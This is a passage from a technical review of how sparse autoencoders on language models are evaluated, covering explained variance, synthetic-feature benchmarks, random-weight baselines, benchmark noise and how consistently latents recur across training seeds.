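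The three scores from Chaudhry, Yano and Monod are comparable with one another, since only L0 changes. Comparisons between sources aren't reliable, even at the same L0. Delisle and Tan's score of 88.7 percent outside PC1 falls between the other team's scores at L0 values of 32 and 128. One might expect this if PC1 mattered little in the other team's data, but nobody has checked whether it did. A published PC1 share or a content FVU would settle most of these questions.

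Mendoza-Smith's relative error for this layer has one advantage over EV. It divides each token's error by the length of that token's activation vector, so a few tokens with massive activations can't dominate the result. However, it isn't comparable with any of these scores.

### What the remaining error contains

Even outside PC1, the SAEs in Delisle and Tan's main comparison leave 11 to 33 percent of the variance unexplained. More capacity reduces this slowly. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 with ten seeds, they changed the number of latents and $k$ one at a time:

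| Latents | $k$ | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 64 | 0.176 |
| 3,072 | 64 | 0.149 |
| 6,144 | 64 | 0.131 |
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.183 |
| 3,072 | 128 | 0.113 |

Doubling the dictionary from 3,072 latents removed 12 percent of the content error, and doubling $k$ removed 24 percent. If each doubling of the dictionary removed 12 percent of the remaining error, halving the error would take more than five doublings.

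*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025), cited by Delisle and Tan, found that much of an SAE's error is linearly predictable from the activation it was reconstructing, so the error isn't just noise. Multiplying the activation $x$ by a fixed matrix gives a good estimate of the error $e$.

Several faults could produce such a pattern. If an SAE made every reconstruction 10 percent too short, the error would be a tenth of the activation, which a matrix can predict perfectly. If the dictionary lacked a direction that the model uses and that is nearly perpendicular to the others, projecting the activation onto that direction would predict the missing part. Errors from selecting the wrong latents are harder to predict with a matrix, because the selection changes abruptly from token to token.

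Linear predictability suggests that much of the error is systematic, but it doesn't identify the cause. Shrinkage is unlikely, since Gao and colleagues found none in TopK SAEs. Directions missing from the dictionary are a more plausible cause, especially when the dictionary is small, like the one with 2,048 latents on Pythia-70m. Measuring how much of the content error is linearly predictable at several dictionary sizes would help test this, and would take very little compute on a model this small.

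## Tests with known answers and random baselines

An SAE that reconstructs activations well, even outside PC1, may still have learned the wrong directions. Many combinations of latents can approximate the same activation, and most are unrelated to the features the model used. Because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, researchers train SAEs on artificial activations made from known features, or compare ordinary SAEs with ones in which some weights are random.

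### How SynthSAEBench builds its features

*SynthSAEBench* makes activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction, adjusted slightly to reduce overlap. A typical feature still has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. (The same number of random directions in Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions would give about 0.18.) The program generates each activation in four steps:

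1. It draws one Gaussian number per feature, with weak correlations between features. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common the feature is. Target firing rates run from 40 percent of samples down to 0.05 percent.
2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A child can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and at most one child of each parent fires.
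3. It gives each active feature a positive strength, usually around 4 or 5. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each active direction by its strength, adds the results together and adds a small fixed offset.

On average 34 features are active. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of SAEs trained on real language models.

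The main recovery score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total cosine is as high as possible:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\cos(d_j, f_{m(j)})\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents, $d_j$ is a decoder direction and $f_{m(j)}$ is the feature paired with it. Suppose one latent has a cosine of 0.9 with "dog" and 0.1 with "cat", and another has 0.8 with "dog" and 0.3 with "cat". Only one of them can be paired with "dog", so the best pairing gives an average of (0.9 + 0.3)/2, or 0.6. If both could be paired with "dog", the average would be 0.85, although the SAE has found only one feature.

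A second score, F1, measures whether a latent fires at the right times. It combines precision (how often the feature is active when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is active).

### Reconstruction and dead latents against recovery

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each setting. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest EV and no dead latents, but poor MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite a low EV, and they had the most dead latents at an L0 of 15. Someone choosing between these two designs by EV and dead latent count would therefore have picked Matching Pursuit, even though its directions were worse.

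Dead latents still hurt performance within a given SAE design. The Matryoshka SAEs lost much of their advantage at low L0, apparently because so many latents had died. Computing an auxiliary loss separately for each nested dictionary left fewer dead latents and improved recovery.

Matching Pursuit gets its high EV from how it selects latents. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Once it has used the right directions, it continues with any others that happen to overlap with the remaining error. With 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best has a cosine of about 0.22 with an arbitrary error, so adding it removes about 5 percent of the squared error. In 1,536 dimensions, the same step removes less than 1 percent. Consistent with this, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions,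 Matching Pursuit's EV rose while its MCC and F1 fell.

The best F1 in these tests was about 0.88, while simple linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Anthropic's model Claude later raised F1 to 0.97 by searching for better designs with occasional human input. Bussmann reports 0.989 from another automated search, which added a check on whether removing each active latent would hurt reconstruction. Both searches optimized for one artificial dataset, so the improvements may not carry over to language models. F1 also depends mostly on when latents fire, so a latent can score well even if its decoder direction is poorly aligned.

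### A more crowded synthetic test

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put 3,200 random features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Nearest-neighbour features have a cosine similarity of about 0.36, more than twice the overlap in SynthSAEBench. The SAEs had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20).

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, so the task was solvable.

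In the more realistic version, firing rates ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs had an EV of about 71 percent, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered only 7 to 9 percent. This is the clearest evidence in either study that EV can't identify the SAE with the right directions, partly because rare features contribute so little variance. At these firing rates, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all firings, so an SAE loses little EV by missing the rare ones.

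Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery as each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent, averaged over the features. Random directions would score about 0.14.

| Design | EV, $k=20$ | Recovery, $k=20$ | EV, $k=100$ | Recovery, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.644 | 94.7% | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.441 | 88.9% | 0.499 |
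| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.322 | 89.1% | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.309 | 84.0% | 0.375 |

The paper correctly presents these results as confirming that high EV can go with low recovery. But the designs also ranked in the same order by EV and by recovery at $k=20$, and in nearly the same order at $k=100$. So EV was a decent guide to which SAE was better in this test, even though its level was a poor indicator of how many features the SAE had found.

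Matryoshka SAEs rank last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. The two teams used different training settings and measured recovery with different scores. MCC averages over the latents, so it doesn't lower a narrow SAE's score for features the SAE has too few latents to represent. Neither ranking is a safe guide to which design to use until someone trains one set of SAEs and computes both scores on it.

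### How far the synthetic data resemble a residual stream

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are directions that add together, and the synthetic data satisfy that assumption exactly, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways, and nobody knows whether that is true. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the number of features, the correlations and the hierarchy without knowing the right values for a language model. A trained model might also arrange its features so that the ones that often occur together overlap less than random directions would.

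The lengths of SynthSAEBench's activations have a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched to layer 10 of Pythia-160m. Lengths that vary so little can't include massive activations like those that produce the dominant PC1 in the same model's middle layers. EV on this benchmark is therefore closer to a score outside PC1 than to the usual EV on Pythia. The mean activation vector is also short compared with the spread of the activations, so the benchmark can't reproduce latent deaths caused by a large mean.

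The benchmark's rarest features have a target rate of one in 2,000 samples, whereas latents on real text can fire only once in 10 million tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted dead latents over a million samples, so a latent that tracked even the rarest feature would fire hundreds of times. Their dead latents are therefore not just detectors for rare features, a possibility that is often hard to rule out on real text. However, the benchmark doesn't measure how well SAEs recover very rare features. Korznikov and colleagues' second dataset includes such features, but they fire independently and have no hierarchy.

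TopK had a large advantage in the crowded test on synthetic data. That advantage disappeared on Gemma-2-2B, where TopK SAEs were no easier to tell apart from random baselines than the other designs were.

### SAEs with frozen random weights

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three handicapped SAEs alongside each normal one:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
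- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They used 500 million tokens and tested two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, an L0 of 160 and three seeds:

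| SAE | EV | Probe with 1 latent | Probe with 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.641 |

The probes are classifiers that predict properties such as a text's topic or sentiment from the few most useful latents. Random guessing would be right half the time. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

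Korznikov and colleagues also measured automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent from its top examples and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. The share of dead latents didn't distinguish the trained SAEs from the frozen ones either. Latents that fire on fewer than one token in a million made up 0.1 percent of the trained SAEs, 0.5 percent of those with a frozen decoder and 1 percent of those with a frozen encoder.

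The paper's summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Trained SAEs had significantly higher EV in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on one-latent probes and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

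The soft-frozen SAE is also far from fully random. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting positions, so each can turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder is free to learn too. Automated interpretability measures when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so a high score could reflect real learning.

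With a stricter limit on movement, a minimum cosine of 0.95, EV fell to 69.1 percent, but one-latent probe accuracy was still 63.7 percent and the causal editing score was still 0.681. The probing and editing tests evidently don't require well-aligned decoder directions.

In the other two layers, similar causal editing scores mean that even the trained SAEs edited poorly. Half of the score rewards leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing probably scores about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE failed completely, with an EV of zero and probes at chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

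Korznikov and colleagues say their results are a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs, and that is a fair reading. The experiment shows how high an SAE can score when one part of it learns little or nothing, and a new design should have to beat that score. It can't show that trained SAEs have learned no real features.

### Language models with random weights

Another baseline randomizes the language model's weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with $k=32$ on Pythia models from 70m to 6.9b, including every layer of Pythia-70m. They compared the trained models with their untrained starting versions and with models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar magnitude. As a control, they replaced the token embeddings in a trained model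 with random vectors, drawing a new one each time a token appeared.

Automated interpretability scores, explained variance, and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions were often similar for trained and random models. Both kinds of model were much closer to each other than to the control, whose interpretability was near chance. The similarity was weaker in small models. Heap and colleagues say that random versions of Pythia-70m had relatively low interpretability scores, and that the gap between trained and random models narrowed as models got larger.

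Loss recovered is no use for this comparison, because a random model predicts text terribly with or without an SAE.

The score that did separate trained models from random ones measures how many different tokens a latent responds to. Heap and colleagues summed each latent's activation on each token across its strongest examples and computed the entropy of that distribution. A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of about 1.39. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models. It generally stayed lower in random models because most latents responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers.

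This suggests why random models score so well. A random network still gives each word a consistent input vector, and multiplying a sum of sparse features by a random matrix gives another sum of sparse features:

$$x = Dz + \text{noise} \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$$

An SAE can find latents for individual words, and a language model can easily describe them. Those latents accurately describe the activations, but they aren't evidence of what the model learned. Heap and colleagues also found some latents in trained Pythia-6.9b that fired on many different tokens and were still easy to explain. The randomized versions of the model lacked latents of this kind.

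A forum answer, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers considered the results valid but partly due to the method used to generate and score explanations. The EV comparison has a separate weakness, because random models have no learned attention sinks and so probably lack the dominant PC1 that raises EV on trained Pythia models. If so, similar EVs would mean that the SAEs reconstructed the rest of the trained model's activations worse than the random model's. Computing content FVU for both models would settle this.

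### SAEBench and the noise in its scores

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Improvements on the usual scores did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse on the usual scores but much better at keeping different concepts in separate latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found the same pattern with known features.

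Dead latents can also distort these other measures, including feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a latent for words starting with "l" might stay silent on "lion" because a "lion" latent fires. According to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, ReLU SAEs first appeared to have little absorption, but they had the most of any design after the team switched to Anthropic's April 2024 training recipe. The team believes the earlier result was due to a high share of dead latents.

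*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) improved the reconstruction of an existing ReLU SAE on Pythia-160m by fine-tuning it with a different activation function. Average probe accuracy barely changed, from 93.69 to 93.71 percent. These probes used all 16,384 latents at once, so they measure whether the latents together contain the information, not how good individual latents are.

Small differences on SAEBench may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one public Gemma-2-2B SAE five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

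| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probe with 5 latents, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probe with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

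(The last two remove latents and measure whether a classifier loses the intended concept without losing others.) The frozen decoder came within 0.029 of the trained SAE on the one-latent probe. That gap is smaller than the smallest reliable difference, so the test may be too noisy to separate them. With five latents, the gap was 0.052, well above the noise.

Retraining the SAE adds another source of variation. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants. Four of those seven were reconstruction scores. On nine of the other 27 measures, each seed gave a different best variant. If the scores were pure noise, this would happen 37.5 percent of the time, or on about ten of the 27 measures.

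Chanin also tested the measures on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. Probes generally tracked MCC, but those using 16 latents were over 99 percent accurate on single features for almost every SAE, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Targeted probe perturbation did not correlate with MCC at its usual setting. Spurious correlation removal gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation between this score and MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when he varied the synthetic data, so results from any single synthetic dataset may be unreliable.

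Of the measures tested, reconstruction error was the steadiest and separated SAEs best, which helps explain why researchers keep using it. But many different dictionaries can achieve the same score, even if that score is repeatable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on 1, 5, 10 and 100 percent of the available data. Many SAEBench scores were close to their full-data values with much less data, while strict one-to-one similarity between individual latents kept improving as data increased.

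## Repeated training runs: how many latents recur across seeds

Training the same SAE twice gives almost the same reconstruction score but a different dictionary. Li trained eight TopK runs on Pythia-70m, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 32$, and their FVU at layer 3 ranged only from 0.1128 to 0.1131. But when Li tried to rebuild one run's decoder directions from those of a run with different starting weights, a single direction was a good enough fit for only 20 percent of them. The rest needed a weighted sum of several directions, or fit poorly even with one.

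A low reconstruction error is no evidence that a particular latent would appear again in a second run. Researchers measure recurrence by training several SAEs and counting the latents that match, and the count depends on how they define a match.

### Matching rules

Most studies compare latents by the cosine between their decoder directions and require at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This threshold is far above what chance produces. Among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.17 with it. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one run's dictionary, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other run, no pair reached 0.7.

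Latents that match by this rule also tend to fire together. On Pythia-70m, Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of each stable latent and those of its match in another run, at both $k = 64$ and $k = 128$. The median correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

Studies differ in how they pair latents across runs. The best-match rule pairs each latent in run A with the most similar latent in run B, even if that latent is already paired with another. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm, as *SynthSAEBench* does, so that no two latents in run A are paired with the same latent in run B.

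Here is a case where the two rules disagree. Run A has three directions in a plane, at 0, 30 and 90 degrees. Run B has two in the same plane, at 10 and 95 degrees, and a third that is perpendicular to the plane. The cosines are:

| | B1 (10°) | B2 (95°) | B3 (perpendicular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | 0.98 | −0.09 | 0 |
| A2 (30°) | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0 |
| A3 (90°) | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0 |

A1 and A2 are near-duplicates, and B1 is the best match for both. One-to-one matching gives B1 to A1 and leaves A2 with B3.

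| Rule | Shared latents | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Best match, starting from A | 3 of 3 | 0.97 |
| Best match, starting from B | 2 of 3 | 0.66 |
| One-to-one | 2 of 3 | 0.66 |

The best-match rule can thus give different results depending on the starting run, and near-duplicates inflate those results. One-to-one matching, however, gives up a close pair if doing so raises the total cosine. Suppose run A has directions at 0 and 90 degrees and run B has them at 40 and −50. The closest pair, 0 and 40 degrees, has a cosine of 0.77, but matching it would leave the other two directions paired at −0.77. The algorithm instead makes two pairs at 0.64, which is too low for any latent to count as shared.

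The choice between best-match and one-to-one matching matters very little on real TopK SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses the best-match rule, and the latents it matched overlapped by 97.8 percent with those matched one-to-one. Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in their Pythia-70m dictionaries, which would explain why the two rules agree.

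Other studies average the cosines instead of counting those above a cutoff. *SynthSAEBench* uses the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to compare latents with true features. The metric works equally well between two trained dictionaries, and Song and colleagues use it that way in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. However, an average doesn't show how the cosines are distributed. An average of about 0.7 could mean that half the pairs have a cosine of 1.0 and half have 0.4, so half the latents are shared, or that every pair has a cosine of 0.69 and none are.

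The abbreviation MCC is also ambiguous. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) calls the average cosine "decoder cosine similarity" and uses MCC for the mean coefficient correlation, which measures whether matched latents have similar activations.

### Pairs of runs on Pythia-160m and Llama

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026, first released in January 2025) uses a stricter rule than most later work. Paulo and Belrose match latents one-to-one twice, first by decoder direction and then by encoder row. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosines are at least 0.7.

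Two TopK SAEs trained from different starting weights shared 42 percent of their latents. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160m, using 8 billion tokens of the Pile. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent.

Most of the unmatched latents were far from matching. The cosine similarities formed two separate groups, one high and one low. They averaged 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner and 0.33 when they chose different ones.

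Paulo and Belrose then did seven more training runs on Pythia-160m. About 35 percent of an average run's latents had no match in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to recur than others, and a large group hardly ever recurs.

Their other comparisons found that:

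- Increasing the number of latents lowered the shared fraction.
- Increasing $k$ lowered it too.
- Longer training raised it.
- On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs.

Dictionary size complicates the comparison with Llama. Paulo and Belrose kept the ratio of latents to input dimensions the same across models, so larger models also got larger dictionaries. The low figure for Llama may come from its dictionary size as much as from its model size. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which they cite, found more than 90 percent of latents shared, but used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs.

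### Pythia-70m at three values of k

Lim and colleagues trained three runs at each $k$ on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, and call a latent stable if its best match reaches 0.7 in both of the other runs. After 1 billion tokens, the shares were:

| $k$ | Latents with at least 100 firings | Stable, out of all latents | Stable, out of those with at least 100 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | at most 66% |
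| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | at most 62% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | about 16% |

(The first two figures in the last column come from dividing the stable share by the share with enough firings, which assumes that every stable latent fires that often.)

A dead latent can hardly match a latent from another run, so dead latents lower the stable share whether or not the latents in use are stable. Most latents were dead at $k = 256$, but this explains only part of the collapse, because only about 16 percent of the frequently firing latents were stable. Between $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the stable share differs by 8.5 points over all latents, but the difference could be as small as 4 points over the frequently firing ones, so latents that rarely or never fire may account for more than half of it.

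Lim and colleagues also replaced the 0.7 similarity cutoff with a separate one for each dictionary, set at the 95th percentile of the similarities expected by chance. The share of latents that matched at $k = 256$ rose to between 12.6 and 15 percent, compared with 65.7 to 83.5 percent at the two lower values of $k$. The collapse at $k = 256$ therefore isn't explained by too high a cutoff either.

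Stability depends heavily on the length of training. Here, the stable share is the percentage of latents that matched in both other runs, out of those that matched in both or in neither. At $k = 64$, it rose from 15 percent after 50 million tokens to 76 percent after 1 billion. The rise was S-shaped at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, but at $k = 256$ the stable share stayed near zero at all six checkpoints, so more training of the same kind seems unlikely to help there.

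The same team trained SAEs with $k = 64$ on the middle layers of three other models:

| Model and layer | Latents | Training tokens | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 8,192 | 1 billion | 64.2% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 6 | 12,288 | 1 billion | 67.2% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 12 | 16,384 | 500 million | 56.2% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 12,288 | 500 million | 57.2% |

The two models with lower shares also had half as much training, so the table doesn't show that model size matters. (The Pythia-160m runs restarted from the beginning of the data after 500 million tokens, so they saw the same text twice.)

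With only three runs, the labels for individual latents are rough. A latent that would recur in half of all possible runs has a 25 percent chance of matching in both of the other two runs and a 25 percent chance of matching in neither. Separating such latents from the reliable ones takes many more runs.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents, $k = 64$ and 1 billion tokens each. For each latent $i$ in one run, they count how many of the other 95 runs contain a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7, and divide by 95:

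$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match}}{95}$$

A latent counts as stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

The average $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75, so two of these runs share about 75 percent of their latents. Only about half of the latents are stable by the 91-run rule. Under Lim and colleagues' rule, which requires a match in only two other runs, the stable share would be roughly 65 to 75 percent. The same set of SAEs can therefore give a figure of 50, 70 or 75 percent, so a published share means little unless the paper also reports the number of runs.

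They also compared five SAE designs on the same layer, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | Active latents per token | EV | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
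| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.)

For TopK, every increase in $k$ improves reconstruction and reduces stability, consistent with the results on both Pythia models. BatchTopK behaves just like TopK, so letting the number of active latents vary between tokens makes no difference.

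At about the same number of active latents, ReLU SAEs are far more stable than TopK SAEs but explain about 6 percentage points less variance. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. When SAEs with similar explained variance (EV) are compared, ReLU and JumpReLU are more stable than TopK but use more active latents. JumpReLU with 93 active latents has the same EV as TopK with 80, and its share of stable latents is about 10 percentage points higher. ReLU with 91 comes close to the EV of TopK with 32, and its share is about 15 points higher. Researchers who can accept more active latents per token can therefore get a more stable dictionary without losing much reconstruction quality, although they then have more latents to interpret for each token.

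Duplicate latents might exaggerate how much more often latents recur across seeds in ReLU SAEs. Choi and colleagues found many near-duplicate directions in their ReLU SAEs, and the best-match rule can match several duplicates to the same latent in another run. But Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one matching, which prevents this, and also found more sharing in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. The advantage is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

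Differences of a few points in the table deserve some caution. The table lists 52.2 percent stable and 9.8 percent unstable latents for TopK at $k = 64$, but another part of the same paper lists 44.7 and 8.0 percent for what appears to be the same setting.

### Training length, width and a random control

More training doesn't remove the unstable group. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget of their main TopK setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, then levelled off near 8 percent, while the stable share kept rising, but ever more slowly. Going from the usual 1 billion tokens to 10 billion therefore reduces the unstable share very little, and most of the later gain in the stable share comes from latents that already recurred in some runs.

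The evidence on dictionary size is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160m, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768 latents raised the stable share at all three layers they tested. Increasing it again to 65,536 raised the stable share at one layer and lowered it at the other two. At layer 7, the stable share fell from 56.9 to 31.6 percent, while 46.8 percent of latents became unstable. They don't explain the change at layer 7. Many latents in the widest dictionary may have died, as in the Pythia-70m runs at $k = 256$, and a count of dead latents would test this.

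The training method doesn't guarantee stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a control, an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed and most latents were unstable across a wide range of cosine cutoffs. Automated interpretability scores could still be high on the untrained model, as Heap and colleagues had found on Pythia. Recurrence across seeds is thus one of the few measures that clearly separate a trained language model from a random one.

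Pooling several runs can produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 directions that recurred most often, and trained the resulting SAE for about 2 million more tokens. Its EV was almost the same as a standard SAE's. They also tried giving low-variance directions more weight in the loss, which reduced instability but made EV much worse.

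On SAEBench, the pooled SAE scored 0.673 on one-latent probes, against 0.656 for the standard SAE, and 0.850 against 0.818 on automated interpretability. Only the interpretability difference exceeds the noise Chanin measured for these tests on a Gemma SAE. Pooling therefore keeps the dictionary about as useful as before, but it requires training several SAEs to get one.

### Data budget

All of the comparisons so far give every run the same amount of data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues instead compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule with three different cutoffs. On layer 6 of Pythia-160m, the shares were:

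| Design | Tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Shared at 0.3 | Shared at 0.5 | Shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 73.9% | 47.8% | 29.8% | 23.5% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 78.1% | 61.1% | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 79.9% | 65.9% | 42.5% | 32.2% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 47.2% | 31.8% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 64.9% | 55.8% | 28.8% | 8.4% |
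| BatchTopK | 50 million | 69.4% | 61.6% | 38.1% | 14.9% |

The cutoff makes a large difference here. After 50 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE shares 62 percent of its latents with the reference at a cutoff of 0.3 and 15 percent at 0.7. Many latents had evidently begun to move toward their directions in the reference but had not come close to them. A moderate change in the cutoff should matter less in Paulo and Belrose's fully trained SAEs, where the cosines form two separate groups.

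The ReLU SAE shares more latents across seeds at every cutoff. At 50 million tokens, the two designs are within 5 points of each other at cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.5, but at 0.7 the ReLU SAE shares more than twice as many latents as the other design.

Two details make the study hard to compare with work on seeds. First, the small-budget runs may have had fewer updates. According to the paper, all runs used the same number of optimisation steps and each run used each activation only once, but these claims are difficult to reconcile with a fixed batch size. Second, the runs seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example matched pairs, all from ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, both latents have the same index number, such as 2782. With independent starting weights, the chance of that for any one pair would be less than 1 in 16,000.

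### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

Choi and colleagues suspected that the encoder makes dictionaries differ between runs. An SAE computes all its activations in one pass, and these are usually not the best activations for the current dictionary. On artificial data with 3,072 known directions, the activations of a TopK SAE had an average correlation of 0.86 with the true ones. Keeping the dictionary fixed and optimising the activations separately for each sample raised this to 0.95. Since the activations determine how each decoder direction is updated, errors in them could lead different runs to learn different dictionaries.

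Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation vector $x$, it finds the latent activations by solving

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{\text{dec}}\,z - b\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

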